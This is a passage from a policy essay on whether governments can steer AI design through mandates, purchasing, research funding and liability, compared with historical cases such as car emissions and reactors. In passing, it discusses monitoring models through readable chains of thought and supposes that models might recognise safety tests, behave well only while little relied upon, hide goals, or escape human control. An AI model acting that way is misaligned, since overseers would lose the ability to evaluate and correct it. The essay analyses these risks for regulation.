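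Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, CAISI could not use most of its new powers until July 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Recruiting evaluators and writing standards takes time, but companies could meanwhile release several more generations of agents, each of which would make a different design harder to establish. A liability rule needs no inspectors or technical standards, so Congress could bring that part of the act into force much sooner.

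## What the eight cases have in common and where they differ

Only one of the eight cases, the American limits on car emissions, is a clear success for safety. The table compares all eight on the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| Case | Lever | What the state favoured, or would favour | Could officials measure it? | Did a workable alternative exist? | Could firms leave the market? | Result so far |
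|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | Mandate | Cleaner exhaust, in practice catalytic converters | Yes | Nearly | No large carmaker could | Converters in practically every new American car by 1980 |
| Nuclear reactors | Purchasing and research funding | Light water in the US, gas cooling in Britain | Not in advance | Yes, several | British suppliers could not | Light water dominates, and nobody imported Britain's AGR |
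| Pentagon software | Purchasing | Ada and formally verified designs | Use of Ada, yes; security, only in part | Ada compilers came late, and few products earned the top grade | Yes, the commercial market was larger | The Pentagon dropped both policies |
| Interpretable AI | Duties to explain, proposed purchasing rules | Decisions that people can understand | In short models, yes; in large networks, not yet | For credit and bail, yes; for general-purpose AI, no | Lenders could not; AI developers can refuse government contracts | Lenders added explanations to opaque models |
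| Readable reasoning | Industry norm, proposed disclosure rules or ban | Chains of thought that overseers can follow | Partly, through proxies | Yes, at an unknown cost in capability | They have no binding rule to escape yet | OpenAI released a model that is harder to monitor |
| Non-agentic AI | Research funding | Scientist AI | Only by inspecting its training | Not yet | Funding binds nobody | A promise of up to C$300 million, but no product |
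| Mathematical guarantees | Research funding | Proof that a system meets a specification | Yes, once somebody has written the specification | For some software | Funding binds nobody | ARIA moved the programme into cybersecurity |
| SAFE AI Act | Liability and mandates | Models less likely to do harm on their own | Damage, often; risk beforehand, poorly | Unclear | Only by giving up American customers | A discussion draft |

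The car emission limits met all three conditions, or nearly did. California's electric car quota had a simple test and a market that carmakers wanted to keep, but there was no battery car that enough people would buy, and the state backed down. It was easy to check whether a program was written in Ada, but programmers and toolmakers had a bigger market elsewhere. British nuclear suppliers had no other customers, so the state got the reactor it had chosen, but that reactor was poor value. Power over companies can get a design adopted, but officials also need good information to choose a design worth adopting.

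Among the AI cases, credit scoring most resembles the car case. Officials can recognise a short, readable model, such models sometimes perform as well as complicated ones, and a bank can't move its American borrowers abroad. Opaque models remained in use because the law required explanations but not readable models. General-purpose agents, which worry safety researchers much more, do badly on the first two of these three conditions.

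### Hayek and the knowledge problem

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the best-known reason to doubt that officials can know enough. He was arguing against central planning of a whole economy, which is far more ambitious than a safety rule. His argument has roughly four premises:

1. The knowledge behind good economic decisions exists only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in many people's heads.
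2. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, and nobody can turn it into statistics for a central authority without losing something important.
3. Circumstances keep changing, so decisions have to adapt quickly.
4. Prices tell each person what they need to know about everyone else's circumstances. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users economise without having to know why.

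Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

The first premise fits frontier AI badly. About five companies build the leading models and hold most of the knowledge about them. That knowledge is private, but a regulator can demand access to it. Such a demand would not work if the knowledge were spread among millions of shippers and shopkeepers. Hayek also mentioned a middle course, handing the planning to an organised industry, which he said few people like once they see it. Britain came close to that when it let the Atomic Energy Authority help assess its own reactor.

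The second premise is a good warning about scores. Hayek pointed out that statistics treat items as identical when they differ in ways that matter for a specific decision. An interpretability score would hide such differences between AI models. Two systems could both score 0.8 even though the unreadable fifth handles grammar in one and determines when the system ignores an instruction in the other. An evaluator who had worked with both systems would know this, but a purchasing officer who saw only their scores would not.

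Hayek made an exception for scientific knowledge, accepting that well-chosen experts might do best there, although somebody still has to choose them. Whether recurrent depth hides a model's reasoning is mostly a scientific question, so his exception would allow a technical regulator to answer it. But he thought officials would lack local knowledge, such as what a hospital or a software company would lose if its AI supplier had to change designs.

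Hayek's premise about prices fails for safety because the price of an AI agent leaves out the damage it might do to strangers. Even a developer with very good local knowledge may therefore get the wrong signal from prices. Of the policy options, strict liability fits Hayek's reasoning best because it would add some of the cost of that damage to the price.

That leaves change, and here AI fits Hayek's argument better than any of the historical cases.

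### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980 how a state could control a new technology early on but doesn't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

This is a true dilemma only if there is also no period in between when the state knows enough and control is still practical. If there is such a period, the state just has to act before it ends.

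Scientists linked smog to car exhaust only in the 1950s, when the petrol engine had dominated for decades. Controlling emissions was still affordable because the catalytic converter could be added without replacing the engine. The cost of acting late therefore depends on whether the safer variant works with what companies already have, as an AI guardrail would but a replacement for trial-and-error training would not.

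The reactor cases are worse than Collingridge's account suggests, because it never became clear which design was safest. A government that waits for evidence about rival AI designs may never find out which is safest either, especially if the harms it worries about are rare.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, looks at knowledge and control separately and finds that a strength in one can make up for a weakness in the other. It identifies three types of risk that societies have handled fairly well:

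- Pollution usually harms people through materials that scientists already understand. A new kind of engine may be unfamiliar, but it doesn't change the chemistry of carbon monoxide.
- Nuclear power and aviation can fail in complicated ways that are hard to predict. But there are few operators, they are technically competent, and almost everybody accepts strict precautions, so engineers can build in several layers of protection.
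- Scientific research can carry risks that nobody knows how to estimate. Governments pay for much of it, and researchers in a field know one another, so a temporary halt is possible.

The article groups artificial intelligence with technologies that are hard to manage because they are so loosely defined that rules tend to cover the wrong things. This describes "AI" as a whole fairly well, since the term includes everything from spam filters to coding agents. It describes frontier models less well. They are more like nuclear power stations in that a few competent companies train them on large, conspicuous collections of chips.

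Reactors and airliners became safer partly because operators ran the same designs for years and studied the small failures. The article notes that knowledge is weakest just after a major innovation, and frontier AI developers produce one every few months. It also describes the usual course of pollution control, in which supporters lose the first round or two, the harm grows, the technology for reducing it improves, and supporters eventually win. This works only if the early damage is survivable and reversible, which was true of dirty exhaust but may not be true of an AI system that escapes human control.

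### What each lever requires officials to know

To know enough, a regulator might need to know which property makes an AI system safe, which design has that property, and whether a given product complies. Some levers require more of this knowledge than others.

| Lever | Which property makes AI safe? | Which design has it? | Does this product comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate that names a design | Essential | Essential | Usually easy to check |
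| Mandate that sets a result | Essential | Not needed, if at least one company can find a way | Often hard to check |
| Purchasing rule | As for the matching mandate | As for the matching mandate | As for the matching mandate |
| Research funding | A plausible idea is enough | A plausible guess is enough, and the state can back several | Matters only when paying for results |
| Strict liability | Not needed by the state | Not needed by the state | Not needed, but a court must trace the harm |

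Liability shifts the first two problems to developers and insurers. The emission limits avoided the second problem at first because Congress didn't specify a device. The EPA ran into trouble when it had to predict whether one device would work in every company's cars, which required knowledge about designs.

Whether regulators should require a result or name a design depends on what they can measure. Suppose they have an 80% chance of being right about which property matters and a 50% chance of being right about which design has it, and can recognise the design without error. A rule that names the design then has a 40% chance of achieving what they want (80% × 50%). If they test for the property directly and the test has a 70% chance of being valid, the chance rises to 56% (80% × 70%). But if models learn to recognise the test and its chance of being valid drops to 40%, testing has only a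 32% chance of success (80% × 40%), which is lower than for naming the design.

Readable reasoning shows that regulators can have one of the three kinds of knowledge while largely lacking the others. There is decent evidence that the property is valuable. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, who said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. The link between the property and a design is much weaker. Jakub Pachocki told critics in September 2026 that monitoring might get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He had an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's November research on pretraining supported him. A regulator would so far have only imperfect proxies for checking compliance.

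The choice of property is also partly political. An expert can estimate how much capability a company would give up to keep its model's reasoning readable, but whether that is worth it depends on how much risk people will accept. Hayek's body of experts has no special authority on that question.

### How quickly the knowledge goes out of date

The 1970 law gave carmakers about five years to meet its limits, and the last of them took effect more than ten years after Congress passed it. The delay harmed people's lungs, but the limits still made sense in 1981 because the chemistry of smog had not changed. AI policy does not yet have limits that would still make sense after such a long delay.

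| Rule, norm or finding | Date | What overtook it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A California bill, SB 1047, covers only models that cost over $100 million to train | Summer 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About 5 months |
| Reasoning models cannot reliably control what they write in their chains of thought | March 2026 | British test results, December 2026 | About 9 months |
| Researchers from the leading companies appeal to developers to protect readable reasoning | July 2025 | Reports about OpenAI's Astra, September 2026 | About 14 months |
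| ARIA plans to pay for AI that can use its mathematical tools | Early 2024 | Commercial models, by November 2025 | Under 2 years |

Winter and Bullock use the bill's threshold as their example. California's governor vetoed the bill, but they argue that its definition would soon have been more or less obsolete anyway. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1, which was then among the best reasoning models in the world. That is less than a sixteenth of the threshold, though it excludes earlier experiments and salaries.

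The July 2025 paper was an appeal with no penalty attached, so the 14 months show how long a voluntary norm held. A law might have held longer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in a post on X cited by Kahn that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, if the report was true. Marcus (2026) referred to the 2025 paper in *Red Alert* within a day of the news. According to Kahn, OpenAI's researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. By that account, OpenAI kept to the norm's purpose while using a technique that the norm's supporters feared.

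Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which is longer than the norm lasted. To see why this matters, suppose a technical assumption has an even chance of surviving any period of 14 months. The chance that it is still true when the rule takes effect is:

```
after 18 months: 0.5^(18/14) = about 41%
after 30 months: 0.5^(30/14) = about 23%   (if drafting and passing the law took another year)
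```

An assumption with a 50% chance of holding for ten years has an 84% chance of holding for 30 months. Those would be modest odds for an assumption about the chemistry of smog. Nobody has measured the survival rate of assumptions about AI, and the four in the table are examples of failures. But lawmakers who base a law on a specific fact about AI architecture should expect that fact not to stay true for long.

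### What kind of rule could last

A rule is more likely to last if it depends on facts that change slowly. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer does harm whatever its architecture, so a liability rule for such break-ins needs no update when architectures change. Duties to report and to give inspectors access also last well. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish how its models' ability to reason without writing out their steps grows as pretraining improves. A regulator could then follow the trend even if developers dropped the technique under debate.

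For rules that do need technical detail, Winter and Bullock recommend leaving the definitions to an agency. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a number written into a statute may stay there for years after it stops making sense. They also suggest if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs, and rules that require companies to manage a risk but let them decide how. The EU's AI Act gives officials considerable freedom to decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, but it is built around models rather than companies, and it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

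Flexibility has a drawback that Winter and Bullock say little about. If officials can easily update a rule, companies can easily lobby them to weaken it, as with California's electric car quota. A company that expects a rule to be weakened has less reason to invest in meeting it.

Congress could let the agency change how it measures readable reasoning, but keep for itself the power to abolish the requirement or lower the level of protection. Companies would then expect the requirement to remain even as the test changed. Because an easier test would also lower the level of protection, the agency would have to show that each new test was at least as demanding as the old one. American courts could object to this arrangement. Winter and Bullock note that the Supreme Court has recently limited how much rule-making power Congress can hand to agencies.

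Collingridge's answer was to choose technologies and policies that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling list several of his methods, such as keeping more than one technical option available, making a technology's performance less sensitive to mistakes, and preventing any single version from becoming too entrenched. He preferred many small units to a few huge ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI instead relies on a few enormous training runs on similar designs. Public money for Scientist AI makes sense as a way to keep a second option available, even for someone who doubts that Scientist AI will win.

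Genus and Stirling also point out that a regulator may be able to avoid big mistakes with a new technology by knowing how similar decisions turned out, without knowing how the technology will behave. An official in 1965 could have known that increasing a pilot plant's size twentyfold, and ordering more of the larger plants before the first one works, tends to end badly, even though nobody could have predicted the AGR's construction problems in detail.

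### Can regulators learn fast enough?

Because there are so few frontier developers, a government could afford to watch all of them. Placing twenty evaluators in each of five companies would cost $100 million a year, even at $1 million per evaluator, including equipment. That is very little compared with what the companies spend on data centres.

Governments have started to build this capacity. According to Winter and Bullock, Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, but they think even the British funding is far too low. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Auditors whom the companies choose and pay are less independent than government staff, but they can start much sooner than evaluators whose role depends on a law that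 Congress has not passed.

Staffing is the main practical obstacle, because private AI companies can pay many times a government salary and government hiring is slow. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. This would help in a sudden crisis, but less with a slow comparison of designs, and the experts' usual employers would often have a stake in the result.

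Evaluators can learn only what somebody knows. They could have told the British government that the AGR's pressure vessel was unfinished, because engineers knew it was, but nobody knew which reactor would prove safest over 60 years. Similarly, an evaluator at OpenAI could find out whether Astra loops its layers and how much, but the company's own researchers can't yet establish whether a model with a clean chain of thought has a hidden goal.

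Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on building this capacity before they need it, since even a 5% chance of improving the outcome of such an important transition would justify the cost. Critics worry that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them, or will abuse them. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock don't recommend wider emergency powers, and most of their recommendations, such as reporting duties and better hiring, would be hard to turn against citizens.

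Winter and Bullock's strategy keeps the government's options open, but it doesn't stop lock-in from narrowing the industry's choice of architectures in the meantime. By the time a government is well informed, the safer alternative might be unaffordable. The government could reduce that risk by funding alternative architectures while it builds expertise, which is compatible with the rest of their proposal.

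Regulators can also gain time by slowing a technology's spread while people learn about it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology that speeds up economic growth but may turn out to be dangerous, and that some industries may be unable to give up after a disaster. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster if nothing goes wrong. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

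As a simpler example, suppose a new kind of AI agent is worth 100 a year if every company uses it. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, and if it is, it has a 50% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs 1,500 at full use. After a disaster, everyone stops using it.

| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use at once | 100 − 150 = −50 | 90 − 75 = 15 | −35 |
| A tenth of full use, then full use if no disaster | 10 − 15 = −5 | 90 − 75 = 15 | 10 |
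| No use | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected loss in the first year of full use is 20% × 50% × 1,500, or 150. By the second year there is a 90% chance that no disaster has happened, and the chance that a dangerous agent is still in use has halved. Starting small is the only policy with a positive total.

This approach is much easier for a regulator than choosing a design, because the regulator has to control only how fast companies put a system to use. It would also slow the increasing returns that lock in the leading design. But the example assumes that limited use reveals the danger as reliably as full use. The policy would fail if an AI system behaved well while few people depended on it and badly later. It would also fail if a developer replaced the agent every few months, because each year of safe use would then be evidence about one no longer on sale.

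### When a national rule reaches the design

A rule about what companies may sell applies to foreign suppliers as well as local ones, as the American emission limits did. It can change a design worldwide if the market is too valuable to give up and making a second version costs too much. This is more likely with rules about architecture, because a second basic design usually means a second training run. If a leading model costs roughly $3.3 billion and a banned design would raise a company's profit in other countries by 10%, the company needs at least $33 billion of profit there before a separate model pays for itself. If the banned design would double that profit, $3.3 billion is enough. A rule will therefore tend to spread unless it reduces capability so much that companies build a separate model for other countries.

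Features that a company can switch on and off spread less well. A developer could run a guardrail or produce written explanations for customers in one country and leave them out everywhere else.

Rules about development are easier to escape than rules about sales. If a state forbids its own companies to train a certain kind of model but lets foreign ones sell it, the work will move abroad and the design will survive. But a rule about sales doesn't cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research. The SAFE draft's tests before internal use would partly close that gap for companies in the United States.

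Some people think competition with China makes it futile to steer AI development through regulation. At a summit in Paris in 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. OpenAI told the US government the same year that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Winter and Bullock hold a milder version of this view. They doubt that restricting AI research in liberal democracies would reduce the risk of catastrophe in the long run, because the research would continue in authoritarian states.

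In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) replies that giving up safety rules to win the race makes sense only if a lead lasts, the rules slow a country down, and getting ahead without safeguards makes that country more secure. He rejects all three claims. Against the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

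That figure supports arguments both for and against safety rules. The gap closed by about half a percentage point a month, so the remaining two points would have lasted less than four months at the same pace. If a country dropped its safety rules to gain a few months, its rival would soon catch up, and both would have unsafe systems. But American developers could also have lost the lead if a rule had delayed them by four months. The figures come from 2024 and early 2025, and the gap in what agents can do may be larger than the gap on tests.

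Abiri's claim that rules need not slow innovation is weaker. He writes that environmental standards created the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD, but the record of California's mandate doesn't support so strong a claim. How much a rule slows developers depends heavily on what it requires. Reporting duties and evaluators would barely slow them. A ban on recurrent depth might slow them more, because the technique makes models cheaper to run when customers are complaining about prices. So the race is a good argument only against design rules that give up a lot of capability.

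Companies copy one another within a country too. Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they expected rivals to adopt looping and take it further. A rule covering all American developers would stop the domestic part of the race even if it had no effect in China.

### Open weights and agreements between states

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run and modify it. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, and no American law could have recalled the copies. A state can still ban local companies from selling or hosting such a model, but such a ban affects banks and hospitals much more than criminals.

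Some safety features are easier to remove from a published model than others. Users can delete a guardrail, write a program that turns a predictor into an agent, or train the model further on their own data. But they can't easily change how its layers connect, because that takes expensive retraining. If the best open model loops its layers, people all over the world will use that design, whatever their governments prefer. The same would be true of an open model with readable neurons. A government that paid for a good one could influence designs in countries where its laws don't apply, though it would also be giving a capable model to people who might misuse it.

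If a safer design makes AI much less capable, rival states would have to accept the loss together, and each would want proof that the others were complying. Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine one way to provide it in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report that ARIA commissioned. Each advanced AI chip would contain a secure processor that could confirm what the chip had done and limit what it could do in future.

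Two states that distrust each other could each supply a processor built to the same specification, and the chip would lock if the two gave different outputs. Aarne and Petrie think that even if this raised the extra cost from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price, it would not rule out the idea. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one in every 1,000 and could always recognise tampering, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip if there were 1,000 of them, and 95% if there were 3,000.

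States would also need to watch the factories, keep a register of chips and deal with the many existing chips that lack the processor. Aarne and Petrie expect that a basic version could grow fairly quickly but strong assurance would take longer. Chips with the processor seem best suited to rules about things it can record, such as how much computation a training run used. To enforce a rule about readable reasoning, states would first have to agree on a test for readability, and the companies that build the models don't have a reliable one yet.
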